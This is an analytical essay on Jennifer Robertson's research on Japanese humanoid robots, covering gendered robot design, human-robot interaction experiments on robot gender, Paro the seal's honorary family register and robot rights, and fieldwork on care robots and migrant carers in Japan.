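# The Influence of Jennifer Robertson's Work on Robot Ethics and Human-Robot Interaction Research

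## Jennifer Robertson's argument about Japanese robots

Jennifer Robertson is an anthropologist of Japan and professor emerita of anthropology and the history of art at the University of Michigan. Since 2007 she has argued that Japan's humanoid robots reproduce conservative ideas about gender, family and nation, however futuristic they look.

Many of Robertson's readers do not study Japan. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) study how people perceive, use and respond to robots, mostly by experiment. Robot ethicists study how people should design, use and treat robots, including whether robots could have rights. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) examine how science and technology shape society and how society shapes them. Robertson has ties to all three fields. She joined the faculty of the University of Michigan's Robotics Institute, and her robotics profile there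 lists robot ethics and robot rights among her interests. In 2016, she gave a plenary talk at the Robo-Philosophy conference at Aarhus University and wrote for a special journal issue on STS in Japan.

Robertson was first known for *Takarazuka: Sexual Politics and Popular Culture in Modern Japan* (1998), a study of a theatre company in which women play all the parts. In *An Oscar for Wakamaru* (2016), she compares the company's actors, who put on masculinity with clothes, voice and make-up, to roboticists, who give a machine a gender with shape and colour.

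Three articles and a book contain the argument about robots:

- "Robo sapiens japanicus: Humanoid Robots and the Posthuman Family" (2007), in *Critical Asian Studies*. The government's vision of life with household robots is a vision of the traditional family carrying on.
- "Gendering Humanoid Robots: Robo-Sexism in Japan" (2010), in *Body & Society*. Roboticists build conventional sex roles into humanoids, a practice Robertson calls robo-sexism.
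- "Human Rights vs. Robot Rights: Forecasts from Japan" (2014), in *Critical Asian Studies*. Robots may acquire a civil standing in Japan ahead of minorities and foreign residents, a prospect she illustrates with the register entry of Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal.
- *Robo sapiens japanicus: Robots, Gender, Family, and the Japanese Nation* (2018), from the University of California Press. The people who design and promote actual robots do so in ways that reinforce the existing sex/gender system and the political and economic status quo.

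The book incorporates the articles. *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, a review for the University of Tokyo (Borthwick, 2020), lists chapter titles that include "Innovation as Renovation", "Embodiment and Gender" and "Robot Rights vs. Human Rights".

### From funding to the family home

Robertson told Daniel White in an interview about her book that humanoid robots are complex and expensive, so their developers depend on state and corporate funding. She infers that, in the book's words, "robots tend to both mirror and embody state and corporate ideologies and priorities". She considers those ideologies conservative. Her reasoning seems to be that a government or company that benefits from present arrangements will not pay for machines that disrupt those arrangements.

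If so, new technology can reinforce old ways of living rather than bring new ones. Robertson calls this "retro-tech", and was already using the term "retro-technology" in her 2010 lecture *Gendering (Humanoid) Robots*.

Robertson's clearest explanation of how values get into robots has little to do with money. She told White that most roboticists are men who assume that women keep the home and men earn the wage, and so design these roles into their robots. A laboratory without state funding might therefore build much the same robots. One of her American examples suggests this. A team based at MIT introduced Jibo in 2014 as "the first family robot", and its makers raised nearly $4 million through crowdfunding. According to Robertson's *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, an essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, the advertisements still placed Jibo in the upper middle-class home of a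 white nuclear family. Funders may well strengthen such assumptions, but designers and customers seem to bring them without being prompted.

### Innovation 25 and the Inobe family

Robertson's main example is Innovation 25, which the Prime Minister's office defined in *What is "Innovation 25"?* as a long-term strategy for innovation and growth, looking ahead to 2025. Shinzō Abe promised it in a policy speech during his first term as prime minister (2006–2007) and put a minister, Sanae Takaichi, in charge. In *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), an essay for The American Interest, Robertson wrote that the plan set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology.

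The Innovation 25 Strategy Council, which drafted the plan, published an interim report in February 2007. The Japanese version, *「イノベーション25」中間とりまとめ* (2007), puts a story about a day in the life of the Inobe family before the first chapter, which starts on page 19. The family's name is short for *inobēshon*, "innovation", and the story also came out as a graphic book that year. The Inobes are a married couple living with their children and their parents, the household that Japanese speakers call the *ie*. A humanoid housekeeper and robotic appliances take over the housework and much of the care of the young and the old. The wife is based at home, and Robertson reads the plan as promising a future in which a woman like her could keep her career by telecommuting. Robertson thinks "renovation" would have been the honest title, since the only new members of this family are the robots.

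The argument for bringing robots into the family is based on demographics. When Robertson described it in 2010, Japan's birth rate was about 1.3 and over 21 percent of the population was older than 65, a share forecast to pass 40 percent by 2050. According to a 1995 estimate, Japan would have needed more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labour force at that year's level, but politicians did not want them. Another remedy was to make better use of women's labour, but women's participation in the workforce had fallen from 55 percent in 1965 to 49 percent in 2006, and Robertson saw little will among politicians or pundits to tackle the discrimination behind the decline. Household robots seemed to make it possible to raise the birth rate without admitting many foreigners or changing the division of labour between husbands and wives. The robots would do the chores and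 nursing that discouraged women from marrying, and women would then marry and have more children.

The official text only partly fits this reading. The final version of the Government of Japan's *Long-term Strategic Guidelines "Innovation 25"*, from June 2007, describes a future in which robots on a home network reduce the time people spend on housework, and telework lets them earn money from home while they look after their children. But officials assigned neither the housework nor the childcare to women. They wrote of "both men and women" raising families, suggested that people would use the time saved for local activities and self-development, and listed higher employment of women among the economic benefits of innovation. They also promised a society "where various stereotypes are defied" and where living alongside people of other nationalities is ordinary.

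The conservative household comes mainly from the Inobe story, which the council left out of its English executive summary. In 2010 Robertson wrote that the government predicts robots will free women to become pregnant, but by 2018 she was calling this assumption "implicit" in the rhetoric, which is a safer claim. Putting a model family at the front of a policy report shows what officials consider a normal family, which is most of what her thesis requires, but it is weaker evidence of what they wanted the policy to achieve.

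The Inobes' robot housekeeper had not arrived by the end of 2025. That December, World Trade Scanner's *Japan's Robotics Legacy Falters as China and the US Surge Ahead* described the country's humanoids as "mostly confined to factories". The government is still enthusiastic, however. Takaichi, the minister who had run Innovation 25, was prime minister by June 2026, when her government announced a plan for 10.5 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public and private investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040, according to RobotToday's *Japan targets $65bn in public-private physical AI investment by 2040*. Robertson's premise about who pays for robots therefore still looks sound, but the picture of the household may be changing. The *Progress Report* from JST, the state's science and technology funding agency, includes a project on a "Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime", and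 it is hard to see how a lifelong companion for one person would restore the three-generation home.

### Her method and her warning about hype

In *Tomoko Tamari Interviews Jennifer Robertson on Robo-Sexism in Japan*, Robertson says an ethnographer's role is to "connect all the dots that people provide". For the robot project, she talked with roboticists, ministry officials, company executives, academics and consumers. She visited laboratories and robot fairs, and read government survey data along with scientific and popular writing in Japanese and English. She also draws on plays, comics, artworks and websites. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, for instance, used to call its household robot Wakamaru "he" and later described it as neither male nor female. Robertson noticed that on one English page the robot's name appeared in a different typeface where she would have expected the old pronoun,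 and she took a screenshot in case the page changed again. She wondered in print whether her lectures and articles had put the roboticists on the defensive.

She described the result to White as montage, a technique she learned partly from John Dos Passos's novels. She sets unlike materials side by side until a link between them becomes visible. This works well for catching details like the typeface, but less well for showing how typical each piece is, and some reviewers have objected to how she selects and joins her evidence.

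Most of that evidence also concerns how people have written about, talked about and depicted robots. The University of Michigan's *Jennifer Robertson Publishes New Book on Robots* describes the book as an ethnography and history of "governmental and academic discourse". In 2010 Robertson told Tamari that her next big project would be fieldwork on robots in everyday life, away from laboratories and expos, in a suburban city in Tokyo Prefecture. Such fieldwork would provide evidence of how families live with robots, and policy documents contain very little evidence of that.

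Robertson has said bluntly that there was not much domestic life with humanoids to observe. She wrote in 2018 that companies speed up their promotional footage, sometimes to ten or thirty times the original pace, and edit it heavily so that jerky machines appear to move smoothly. Most robots were still prototypes that the public saw under controlled conditions, in showrooms, shopping malls, science museums and a few closely monitored schools, nursing homes and hospitals. Mitsubishi put a hundred Wakamarus on sale in the autumn of 2005 at around $14,000 each, and they sold, but the company closed most of its robotics division in 2009. Jibo's makers had shut down by the time she spoke to White. She wanted anthropologists as well as engineers to stop adding to the excitement about robots.

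Robertson's own 2010 essay repeated a market forecast that Japan would have more than 18.6 million household robots in 2016, and she wrote that every household was likely to own at least one by then. Ten years later she told Huang (2020), in *Jennifer Robertson on Roboticization in Japan*, that real robots are "rather clunky and far from impressive", and that the ones people find useful at home are vacuum cleaners, toilets and rice cookers. In her view, humanoids are valuable for their spin-offs. Honda's walking robot ASIMO, for example, led to devices that support nurses' backs.

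The warning narrows the thesis. A humanoid that nobody owns cannot relieve anyone of housework or teach a child about women's roles. Robertson mostly documents plans, prototypes and advertisements, which can matter a good deal because they influence public spending and shape what people expect of the future. They are evidence that designers imagine a conservative household, but they do not yet show that robots make households more conservative.

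### Four uses of a cited work

Later scholars who cite Robertson use these claims in very different ways. Some cite her in passing, in a list or a footnote, to show that somebody has written on a subject such as gender and robots, and their own arguments do not depend on her work. Others borrow a concept, such as robo-sexism, and use it in their own analysis. Some test a claim by turning it into something measurable and collecting data that could contradict it. Others dispute a claim by arguing that Robertson has the facts or their meaning wrong, usually based on other fieldwork or documents.

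Only work that tests or disputes Robertson's claims helps show whether she is right. Borrowing one of her concepts suggests only that other people found it useful, because people often adopt a term without checking the claim it came with. Some of her claims are also easier to test than others. Experimenters can vary a robot's hair or voice and see how people respond. Testing whether state funding makes robots conservative would require comparing robots from laboratories with different funders, and the Jibo case suggests that the comparison might not support her claim.

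Citation counts do not distinguish between the four uses of Robertson's work. A ten-page critique of her errors adds as much to her total as a single admiring mention. Counts also miss indirect influence. *Gendered Robots*, a 2017 article by Alesich and Rigby on the social effects of giving robots a gender, describes designers who hark back to an earlier era in a process "known as 'retro-tech'". Scopus listed 53 citations of the article as of April 2026, and any citing author who took the idea from it without also citing Robertson added nothing to her count. Her 2007 article and 2018 book share a main title, so a careless reference can credit a citation of one to the other. Scholarly indexes also omit broadcast interviews, such as the one she gave BBC Radio 4 in August 2010 about the robo-sexism article.

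## Robot gender in human-robot interaction research

Robertson's article on robo-sexism, "Gendering Humanoid Robots", came out in June 2010. Tamari quotes its thesis that humanoid robots are "the vanguard of posthuman sexism". Robertson uses "posthumanism" to mean the merging of people and machines, so she is arguing that a supposedly new kind of being keeps the old sex roles. She had made the same argument in a 2009 lecture, where, according to MIT's summary, she said that Japanese roboticists assign gender to their machines based on rigid assumptions about women and men.

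### How a robot gets its gender

In *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, Robertson explains that roboticists can gender robots without sexist intent, because they mostly take for granted the division of labour between men and women that they grew up with. Once they decide what job a robot will do, they have more or less decided its gender, and they then choose its shape, colour, voice and clothes to match. Alsok's Guard Robot D1 is a security robot, so it is big, bulky and dark blue, like a police officer in uniform. Flower Robotics intended Posy to be a receptionist and modelled it on a flower girl at a church wedding, with a slender white body, puffy cheeks, a page-boy haircut and a gossamer dress. Robertson does not expect women engineers to do better automatically, since they may never have questioned these conventions either.

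Roboticists also model their robots on the people around them. One example in Robertson's 2010 article is a gynoid, a robot that closely resembles a woman, from Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory. Its face is an average of the faces of young Japanese women. Robertson told Tamari that roboticists generally give their machines generic "Japanese" faces and are more invested in gender than in ethnic differences.

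Robertson explains why shape and clothing matter so much by borrowing the phrase "cultural genitals" from Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna's *Gender: An Ethnomethodological Approach* (1978). People rarely see a stranger's genitals, so they decide whether someone is a man or a woman from hair, dress, posture and speech. In everyday life these signs indicate gender, as biological genitals are supposed to. A robot usually has only these signs, so whoever chooses its wig and voice also chooses its gender.

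Designers can also change a robot's gender. Ishiguro's laboratory was training a gynoid called Geminoid-F to take patients' medical histories in hospitals. In 2011 consumers asked why only female robots were learning to be nurses. The makers changed Geminoid-F's hairstyle and clothes, lowered its voice and named the result Kurokawa-kun. This does not quite fit the picture of designers as rigid, because they changed the robot when consumers complained. However, they had originally made the nurse female, and the male version was conventionally masculine.

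### Wakamaru's skirt

Robertson uses Wakamaru, Mitsubishi's household robot, to show that people need local knowledge to read "cultural genitals", the outward signs of gender. When she shows her students at Michigan a picture of the yellow, cone-shaped machine, almost all of them see a "fembot", because its body flares like a petticoat. That reading is sensible by American standards, but Mitsubishi designed the robot as a boy. The cone combines the outline of samurai armour with that of the *hakama*, a pleated garment that men wear over a kimono. The robot's name comes from the childhood name of Minamoto Yoshitsune, a twelfth-century samurai, and the company used to add *-kun*, a suffix for boys' names.

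The example illustrates Robertson's point well but is weak evidence for it. She doesn't say how many students there were or report showing the picture to a Japanese class, where some people might also see a skirt. The example also complicates her argument, because if users can miss the gender that a company built in, a designer's stereotype does not necessarily reach them.

Oriza Hirata's 2008 play *I, Worker* is a more controlled example of the same point. Hirata cast two Wakamarus as a married couple's domestic robots, Momoko and Takeo. Momoko wears an apron and Takeo wears a bow tie. Momoko has a higher voice, speaks more slowly and keeps its arms close to its body, while Takeo stands with its arms at its sides and moves in straighter lines. The robots are the same model, so they differ only in costume, voice and choreography. In Robertson's view, such performances reveal that gender is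 changeable but then restore the two conventional options.

### From observations to a checklist

Alesich and Rigby (2017) made Robertson's observations portable. They cite the 2010 article for two sets of physical features:

- Female robots have slender bodies with the machinery hidden under clothing or "skin", rounded cheeks, slim necks and almond-shaped eyes.
- Male robots have muscular bodies with the machinery showing, squarish heads, angular jaws, firm chins, sturdy necks and straight shoulders.

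They then apply the list to robots from Japan and the United States, and find that it fits HRP-4C, a Japanese robot in female form, and Atlas, an American robot they class as male. This is borrowing in the sense of the previous section, extended modestly to a second country. Two robots are too few to show how common the pattern is. The list is also biased, because it counts any humanoid's exposed machinery as a sign of maleness, even if the engineers simply saw no reason to cover it.

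Alesich and Rigby are more hopeful than Robertson about where gendered robots could lead. They agree that such robots are likely to entrench stereotypes, but suggest that people who see a robot change gender with a wig may start to wonder why human gender is fixed.

Others have objected to lists of this kind. According to a conference poster on robophilosophy that examines Robertson's article, academic writing about social robots risks reproducing the stereotypes it criticises. The proposed remedy is to treat robots as part of a social system instead of reducing gender to physical attributes. *The Making of Gendered Bodies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) similarly argues that the gendering of robots involves more than stereotyped cues that anyone can read. This criticism applies more to the checklist than to Robertson's own account, which starts from jobs and the sexual division of labour,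 though readers who know only the checklist could easily miss this.

Sparrow, Horn and Eyssel (2023) list Robertson's work among six earlier works on which they build. They say they add a fuller treatment of how sex relates to gender, a broad account of what leads people to gender a robot, and a discussion of the ethical questions alongside the empirical ones. They also consider whether a robot could really have a sex, and argue that some robots may if being male or female consists in other people treating one as such. Their argument does not depend on Robertson's findings, so the first citation is a passing one, but they cite her again as an example of what discourse analysis can contribute.

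### What happens when experimenters change the gender

Perugia and Lisy (2023), in *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, reviewed experiments that gave the same robot at least two genders and compared how people responded. Their search of five databases in May 2021 returned 553 papers. They removed duplicates, covers and tables of contents, then read the abstracts, which left 217 papers. After skimming these, they dropped 169, mostly because the researchers had not varied the robot's gender or had used a different robot for each gender. They read the remaining 48 in full and kept 35, with 3,902 participants in total.

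They required a single robot to make the cues that signalled its gender easy to identify. When researchers use two different machines, differences in material, body parts or human likeness might influence which cues they choose. Most experimenters changed the voice, often along with the name. A few changed the face, hair, clothes or body proportions.

Across the 35 papers, the researchers measured 132 outcomes. The robot's gender by itself had a statistically significant effect on 22 of them, or 17 percent. It had no such effect on any of the 15 measures of likability, the 10 of competence or the 8 of acceptance. Where it did have an effect, people mostly judged the robots according to gender stereotypes. In one experiment, Eyssel and Hegel showed 60 people pictures of Flobi, a robot with interchangeable hair and lips. Participants attributed more communal traits, such as warmth, to the long-haired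 version and more agentic traits, such as assertiveness, to the short-haired version. They also thought each version was better suited to the tasks conventional for its gender.

Perugia and Lisy conclude that gender looks "more harmful than useful" as a design feature, since it encourages stereotyping and does little to make people like or accept a robot. This seems broadly right, but the evidence is messier than the conclusion:

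- With 132 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about seven would come out significant by chance even if gender did nothing. Twenty-two is well above that, but some of the individual effects are probably flukes.
- A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, and several studies were small. One had 20 participants and another 24.
- Thirteen of the papers report no check of whether participants saw the intended gender. In another, the check "succeeded" although people placed both the male and the female robot on the feminine side of the scale.
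- The clearest stereotyping came mainly from studies that used pictures. People might respond differently to a robot in the room, or after a month with one.

Averages can also hide effects that depend on the situation. The robot's gender combined with another factor, such as the participant's gender, to affect 32 of the outcomes. Men in one study approved of a male robot that firmly refused an immoral request, but disliked a female robot that did the same. In another, every participant was willing to follow health advice from a childlike male robot, but only half would take it from an adult-sounding female one.

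Perugia and Lisy added five studies from 2021 and 2022 without analyzing them in full, and these also complicate the finding on acceptance. In the studies set in service work, people generally preferred female robots or robots of their own gender.

*Designing Robot Identity* (2024) reports three online studies, with 65, 93 and 273 participants, in which voice and clothing reliably established a robot's perceived gender. These results are good support for the idea of cultural genitals, at least as an account of how users perceive robots. Grassini and colleagues (2026) found that people judged robots with masculine bodies better suited to traditionally masculine tasks, but the robot's body made no difference for feminine tasks. *Mind the Context!* warns that a questionnaire's design can affect the gender people attribute to a robot.

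Leaving out gender cues does not guarantee that people will see a robot as neutral either. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, concludes that people tend to think of robots as male by default. In one study it covers, participants had to name a robot with no human features, and only 1 percent chose a female name. In an experiment in Perugia and Lisy's review, people saw a robot with no gender cues as more male than the same robot in a man's hat. Mitsubishi's later description of Wakamaru as neither male nor female may therefore have had little effect on how people saw it.

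### Do the experiments test her claim?

Perugia and Lisy distinguish between encoding, when designers put gender cues into a robot, and decoding, when users attribute a gender to it. Robertson's claim is about encoding. She asks why a laboratory makes a robot receptionist a girl, as part of her broader thesis that robots carry the values of the state and the companies that fund them. An experiment in which the researcher assigns the robot's gender cannot answer that question, because it measures how users respond, and their responses do not show whether designers acted on stereotypes.

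The same distinction explains why Perugia and Lisy, in the best-known review of experiments on robot gender, use Robertson for a definition and do not set out to test her claims. They cite her second-hand, through an experiment by Bryant and colleagues, who took the term "gendering" from her and defined it as attributing gender to a robot through voice, name, physique or other features. Perugia and Lisy call the definition fitting but incomplete, because it covers only the designer's side.

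This research also contains some evidence about designers, because the experimenters were designing robots too. They gave female robots pink earmuffs, a pink ribbon and a flower hair clip, and male robots a man's hat and bow ties. Almost none explained why they chose these cues, and many used the default voices and faces that came with the software or the robot. Only 9 percent of the papers defined gender. This looks very much like the habit Robertson describes, in which technical people use conventional signs of gender without thinking about them. However, experimenters have a reason to exaggerate these signs, since they need participants to notice the difference. A company selling a receptionist robot doesn't have that reason, though it may have commercial reasons to exaggerate them.

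Customer demand is the main alternative to Robertson's explanation for gendered robots. She notes that in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", the factory's director says he makes female models because customers want them as waitresses and secretaries. Real companies might give the same reason. User experiments provide indirect evidence on this point. If gender rarely makes people like or accept a robot more, customer demand is a poor explanation for most gendered robots, and designers' habits are a better one. Service robots are the exception, and they include many of the receptionists and hosts that Robertson has in mind.

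Finding out which explanation is right requires studying designers. Robertson talked with roboticists, and she told Tamari there was "no question" that they were reproducing conventional gender roles. But in the 2016 essay she infers designers' assumptions mainly from finished robots, company websites and plays. Sparrow, Horn and Eyssel recommend laboratory ethnography, in which a social scientist works alongside the engineers and records how they talk about their machines. They also raise the possibility that the engineers don't think of a robot as having a gender but its users do.

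At least one anthropologist has looked more closely at roboticists' ideals, in a 2022 conference paper on the makers of ERICA, an android in the form of a woman. The paper described the robot as a standardised human form fitted to prescribed gender roles, which agrees with Robertson. But the roboticists were apparently looking for standards under which an algorithm could work well in a body that interacts with people, and their ideal did not include sensitivity to the negative associations of those roles. Conventional femininity may have appealed to them as a ready-made standard. If so, the outcome matches Robertson's prediction but has little to do with attachment to the traditional family, though this evidence comes from only one laboratory.

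### Beyond Japan

Robertson extends the problem beyond Japan in a later lecture, *Robo-Sexism* (2022), subtitled "Gendering AI and Robots in Japan and the United States (and Elsewhere)". The general pattern does seem to appear in other countries. Alesich and Rigby cite a survey of 198 young adults in Singapore who felt more comfortable with a male security robot and a female cleaning robot, and they note that most American voice assistants launched with female voices. The particular signs of gender are less widely shared, as Wakamaru's American audience showed. The findings about users in Singapore also do not show whether Japanese designers are more conservative than others, which is the part of the argument that depends on Japan's politics.

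Writers who cite Robertson's 2010 article sometimes do not mention that it is about Japan. Axelsson (2025), in *Speculative Design of Equitable Robotics*, asks what robots by and for LGBTQ+ people might be like. One argument for building them is that designers already give robots conventional identities. Axelsson cites Robertson's article once, as evidence that human-shaped robots have been "particularly sexist" in function and appearance. The argument needs this claim to be true of robots in general, not only those in Japan.

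Bhardwaj (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Automating Sexual Injustice* without citing Robertson. Bhardwaj argues that makers of female sex robots build in male fantasies and ignore research on women's sexual responses, drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on how people wrong others by discounting what they know. The evidence has the same gap, however, because Bhardwaj infers what designers value from their products and from earlier criticism, without interviewing them.

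Researchers could test part of the general claim with existing data. Perugia and Lisy point to ROBO-GAP, a dataset of how feminine, masculine or neutral each of 251 humanlike robots seems to people. Researchers could sort these robots by country and intended job to see whether receptionist robots look more feminine than guard robots, and whether the difference is larger in Japan.

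## Robot citizenship, robot rights and migrant care workers

In her 2014 article "Human Rights vs. Robot Rights", Robertson turns from how engineers design robots to what standing a society gives them. She wrote that nationwide surveys suggest Japanese citizens are more comfortable living and working with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers. Some roboticists and politicians also favour citizenship for robots. Yet the Japanese state has a poor record on the human rights of ethnic minorities and foreign residents, including people whose families have lived and worked in Japan for generations. Robertson thought robots might gain civil status before those people did.

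The largest of these minorities is the Zainichi Koreans, made up of people who came or were forcibly brought to Japan while it ruled Korea (1910–1945) and their descendants. Robertson put their number at around 900,000, a third of whom had become Japanese citizens. She also thought Japan was keeping out carers it needed. Too few Japanese people wanted such low-paid work, but the government set a language exam so hard that trained nurses and carers from the Philippines and Indonesia could rarely pass it.

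Robertson connects this to conservative ideas about rights. A draft constitution from the Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed Japan for most of the time since the 1950s, describes human rights as "entitled by the State" and the household as the basic unit of society. If rights come from belonging to a Japanese state and household, a household robot is surprisingly well placed to receive them. Robertson remarks that, in theory, an intelligent Japanese humanoid could become the head of a household.

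Her claims about people and about robots need different evidence, and the evidence about people is much better.

### What the surveys can show

James Wright, who wrote his doctorate on care robots in Japan, discusses the government surveys Robertson refers to in a 2019 article. The surveys indicate that a significant share of the public opposed foreign caregivers. Wright notes that Robertson also warns that such surveys can be used to manipulate public opinion.

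Her caution is sensible. Someone who opposes foreign carers also does not necessarily want a robot, because most respondents probably have a Japanese carer in mind as the alternative. To show that people prefer robots to foreigners, a survey would have to ask the same respondents about both, and preferably tell them that no Japanese carer was available. Without that, the surveys are reasonable evidence that people are reluctant to accept foreign carers, but they only weakly support the claim that people prefer robots.

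### Paro's family register

*Robots and Rights* (Schröder, 2021) quotes at length Robertson's account of Paro, the therapeutic robot seal that Takanori Shibata designed. On 7 November 2010, the mayor of Nanto City in Toyama Prefecture granted one Paro its own *koseki*, the register in which Japan records a family's births, marriages and deaths. The entry named Shibata as the father and gave 17 September 2004 as the date of birth. In Robertson's reading, having a Japanese father entitles Paro to a koseki, which "confirms the robot's Japanese citizenship". It seems to matter less that Paro is a machine and not humanoid.

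Jones (2018), in *The Robot Koseki*, explains the law behind the register. Jones is a law professor in Kyoto who mentions neither Paro nor Robertson, so applying his account to the seal is an inference, though a fairly easy one. The main rules are:

- Under Article 6 of the Family Register Act, a register covers a married couple and any children who share their surname, or a person without a spouse and any such children.
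- Only Japanese nationals can have a koseki. Nationality passes mainly from parent to child, and a foreign spouse appears only as a note in the Japanese partner's register.
- The register can show only family relationships that the Civil Code provides for.
- Officials reject filings that do not fit. One office refused to register a baby under the name Akuma ("devil"). In 2013 the Supreme Court upheld another refusal, because the parents would not tick a box stating whether their child was born in or out of wedlock.

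It is hard to see how a robot could be entered in a system this strict. The Civil Code has no provision for a person to be the legal father of a machine. Even if it had, Article 6 would normally put a young child in the parent's register, not its own. A real entry would also have the strange implication that Shibata must support the seal and that it could inherit from him, because parents and children owe each other support under the Civil Code and families use koseki extracts to prove who the heirs are.

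Nanto's document was therefore almost certainly honorary. Robertson calls it a "special family registry", and in her notes, shortly after one about Paro, she refers readers to an encyclopedia entry on the *tokubetsu jūminhyō*, or special residence certificate. An ordinary *jūminhyō* proves where somebody lives, and people need it to do things such as enrol their children in a local school. Municipalities also issue honorary versions to animals, statues, snowmen and fictional characters. In the early 2000s a ward office in Yokohama gave one to Tama-chan, a bearded seal. Schröder quotes only Robertson's English description of Paro's certificate, not the exact wording that would show whether Nanto was imitating a family register or a residence register, but neither kind of imitation would make a robot a citizen.

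Nanto may also have honoured this robot simply to gain publicity for the town, since it was a successful local product. *PARO for Emotional Support* (2019), a product sheet from the Japanese space agency JAXA, places the business's headquarters in Nanto and lists overseas offices in cities including Chicago, Paris and London. Naming the inventor as the father fits this playful reading, because it follows Osamu Tezuka's well-known comic *Astro Boy*. The comic includes ten laws for robots, which Robertson discusses, and in Jones's translation the last one requires a robot to call the human who made it "father".

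### Whom the registers leave out

When Paro received its certificate, Japan excluded foreign residents from both the koseki and the ordinary residence registry, and municipalities recorded them in a separate "alien registration" system. A 2012 reform brought them into the residence registry, which Jones says has been growing in importance while the koseki declines. By the time Robertson's article appeared, foreign residents could therefore get real residence certificates, which are also issued in honorary form to snowmen.

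After the reform, foreign residents still could not have a koseki without becoming Japanese citizens, which required giving up any other nationality. Robertson also cites a 2014 news report of a Supreme Court ruling that foreign residents cannot claim welfare benefits. By 2014, then, the contrast she draws had weakened for residence but remained for citizenship and some of its benefits.

Paro does not support Robertson's claim if she means that robots are gaining legal status in Japan. But she may mean that officials show whom they welcome by whom they are willing to register, even in fun. That claim still holds, because a certificate can matter without having legal force. Jones mentions that Sapporo began recognising same-sex couples in 2017 with certificates that conferred no legal rights. The certificates still allowed partners to receive life insurance money and family discounts on mobile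 phones.

But the symbolic reading supports a smaller conclusion than Robertson's. A city gives up nothing by giving a seal a certificate, and honouring a snowman does not rank it above any person. A mayor's promotion of a local product is also a poor guide to the national government's views on immigration. The certificate does illustrate that officials can be playful about family and belonging with a robot while applying the same categories strictly to people.

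The koseki, Japan's household register, is better evidence for Robertson's concern about human rights. In *Jus Koseki*, Krogness (2014) describes household registration as central to Japanese governance and society since the seventh century. The modern register has sometimes determined who was Japanese regardless of ancestry. In 1952, when Japan lost its colonies under the peace treaty, the Ministry of Justice directed that people in Korean or Taiwanese registers would lose their Japanese nationality. According to Jones, this applied to ethnic Japanese people who had married into Korean or Taiwanese families, but not to Koreans and Taiwanese who had married into Japanese ones.

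The register still greatly affects people's lives. The Japanese text of the constitution grants rights to *kokumin* (Japanese nationals), and the Supreme Court has had to decide how far those rights extend to everyone else. Some people with a claim to be Japanese are also missing from the register. Jones cites an estimate that about 3,000 children born in Japan each year go unregistered, and some reach adulthood without identity papers. Robertson could have used this history to make her argument about minorities and foreign residents without mentioning Paro.

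### From honorary seal to first robot citizen

Schröder, a philosopher at the University of Würzburg, takes the Paro story literally. He writes that the idea of robots acquiring Japanese civil status "became a reality". He names Paro as the first robot to be granted citizenship, before Sophia, a humanoid that became a Saudi citizen in October 2017. He also says Japanese households can legally adopt robots. His account of Paro's register relies only on Robertson.

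Schröder then moves directly to Jones, which makes the legal claim look better supported than it is. Jones models a robot registry, which does not yet exist, on the koseki. Industry could set it up, and it would give each robot an identifying number and record its maker, programmer, owner and user. The law would treat robots as "perpetual children", so that somebody could always find the humans responsible for them. Jones wants to make liability clear and regards robot personhood as a largely speculative question. Schröder recognises that this scheme does not need robot rights, but he doesn't notice that the koseki rules Jones describes exclude Paro.

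Schröder represents the human side of Robertson's argument less well. He quotes most of the first half of her abstract, up to the sentence about support for robot citizenship, but leaves out the next sentence, which is about Japan's human rights record. His chapter therefore mentions foreign carers only as people whom the Japanese public likes less than robots. He also repeats her survey claim without the warning about manipulation that Wright noticed.

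The mistake about Paro does little to weaken Schröder's own conclusions, neither of which depends on it. He is convinced by the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson's argument that people should not build machines that deserve moral concern, even though they could. He adds that people should avoid treating robots disrespectfully, for humans' sake rather than the robots'. However, a reader who trusts the chapter will wrongly believe that Japan has already made a robot a citizen.

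Robertson observes that much of the Euro-American literature focuses on capacities, such as self-awareness, that would qualify a robot as an autonomous agent. Writers on robot rights outside Japan also tend to assume that a self is singular, rational and complete. Anthropologists have described the self in Japan as partly dependent on relationships and circumstances, and psychological anthropologists increasingly think this is normal in other cultures too. If so, looking for such capacities in a robot may reflect one culture's idea of a person.

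This brings her close to Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology whom she cites. As Schröder explains, Coeckelbergh thinks moral standing grows out of relations between humans and other entities, and he doubts that it can be determined from an entity's properties. Paro's honorary standing fits this view well, since it came from having a "father" and a home town. But Paro is also an awkward example for the relational view, because people can feel more warmly towards a toy seal than towards the immigrant next door. Anyone who bases moral standing on relations then has to explain why the immigrant still has the stronger claim, which is the question Robertson's title raises.

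### Testing the choice between robots and migrants

Robertson describes Japan as hoping that robots will spare it from admitting foreign workers. Wright studied whether robots could do this. He spent seven months doing fieldwork at a public home for the elderly, which he calls Sakura, while it was introducing three types of care robot, including Paro and SoftBank's humanoid Pepper.

Sakura had 80 residents and 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time. The residents' average age was 89, and almost all had some degree of dementia or a significant physical disability. More than half used wheelchairs. Homes like this are demanding settings for robots, but they are also where replacing human carers would save the most labour.

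Wright found that the robots gave the staff more tasks, made their work less skilled and raised the home's overall costs. The robots came between carers and residents, but the home still needed the carers. He interviewed managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought robots, as well as people from robotics companies, and heard substantial evidence that homes largely stopped using the robots within a few months. He also found that care staff in Denmark rejected a remotely operated Japanese robot because it took up extra time.

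Wright concludes that robots are unlikely to replace human carers in the foreseeable future, so the supposed choice between robots and migrants is misleading. Robots might even make it easier to employ migrants, because a carer needs less Japanese and less knowledge of local customs if a machine leads the exercises or the conversation. He thinks care homes could then bring in more foreign carers, but that care work would become less secure and less valued.

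Songs are a good example of the barrier Wright describes. Sakura held frequent karaoke sessions and weekly music therapy, and Japanese carers and many other people told him that foreigners could not be properly accepted because they did not know the traditional songs. The manager wanted Pepper to sing local songs or the national anthem, but the home could not choose what the trial model sang.

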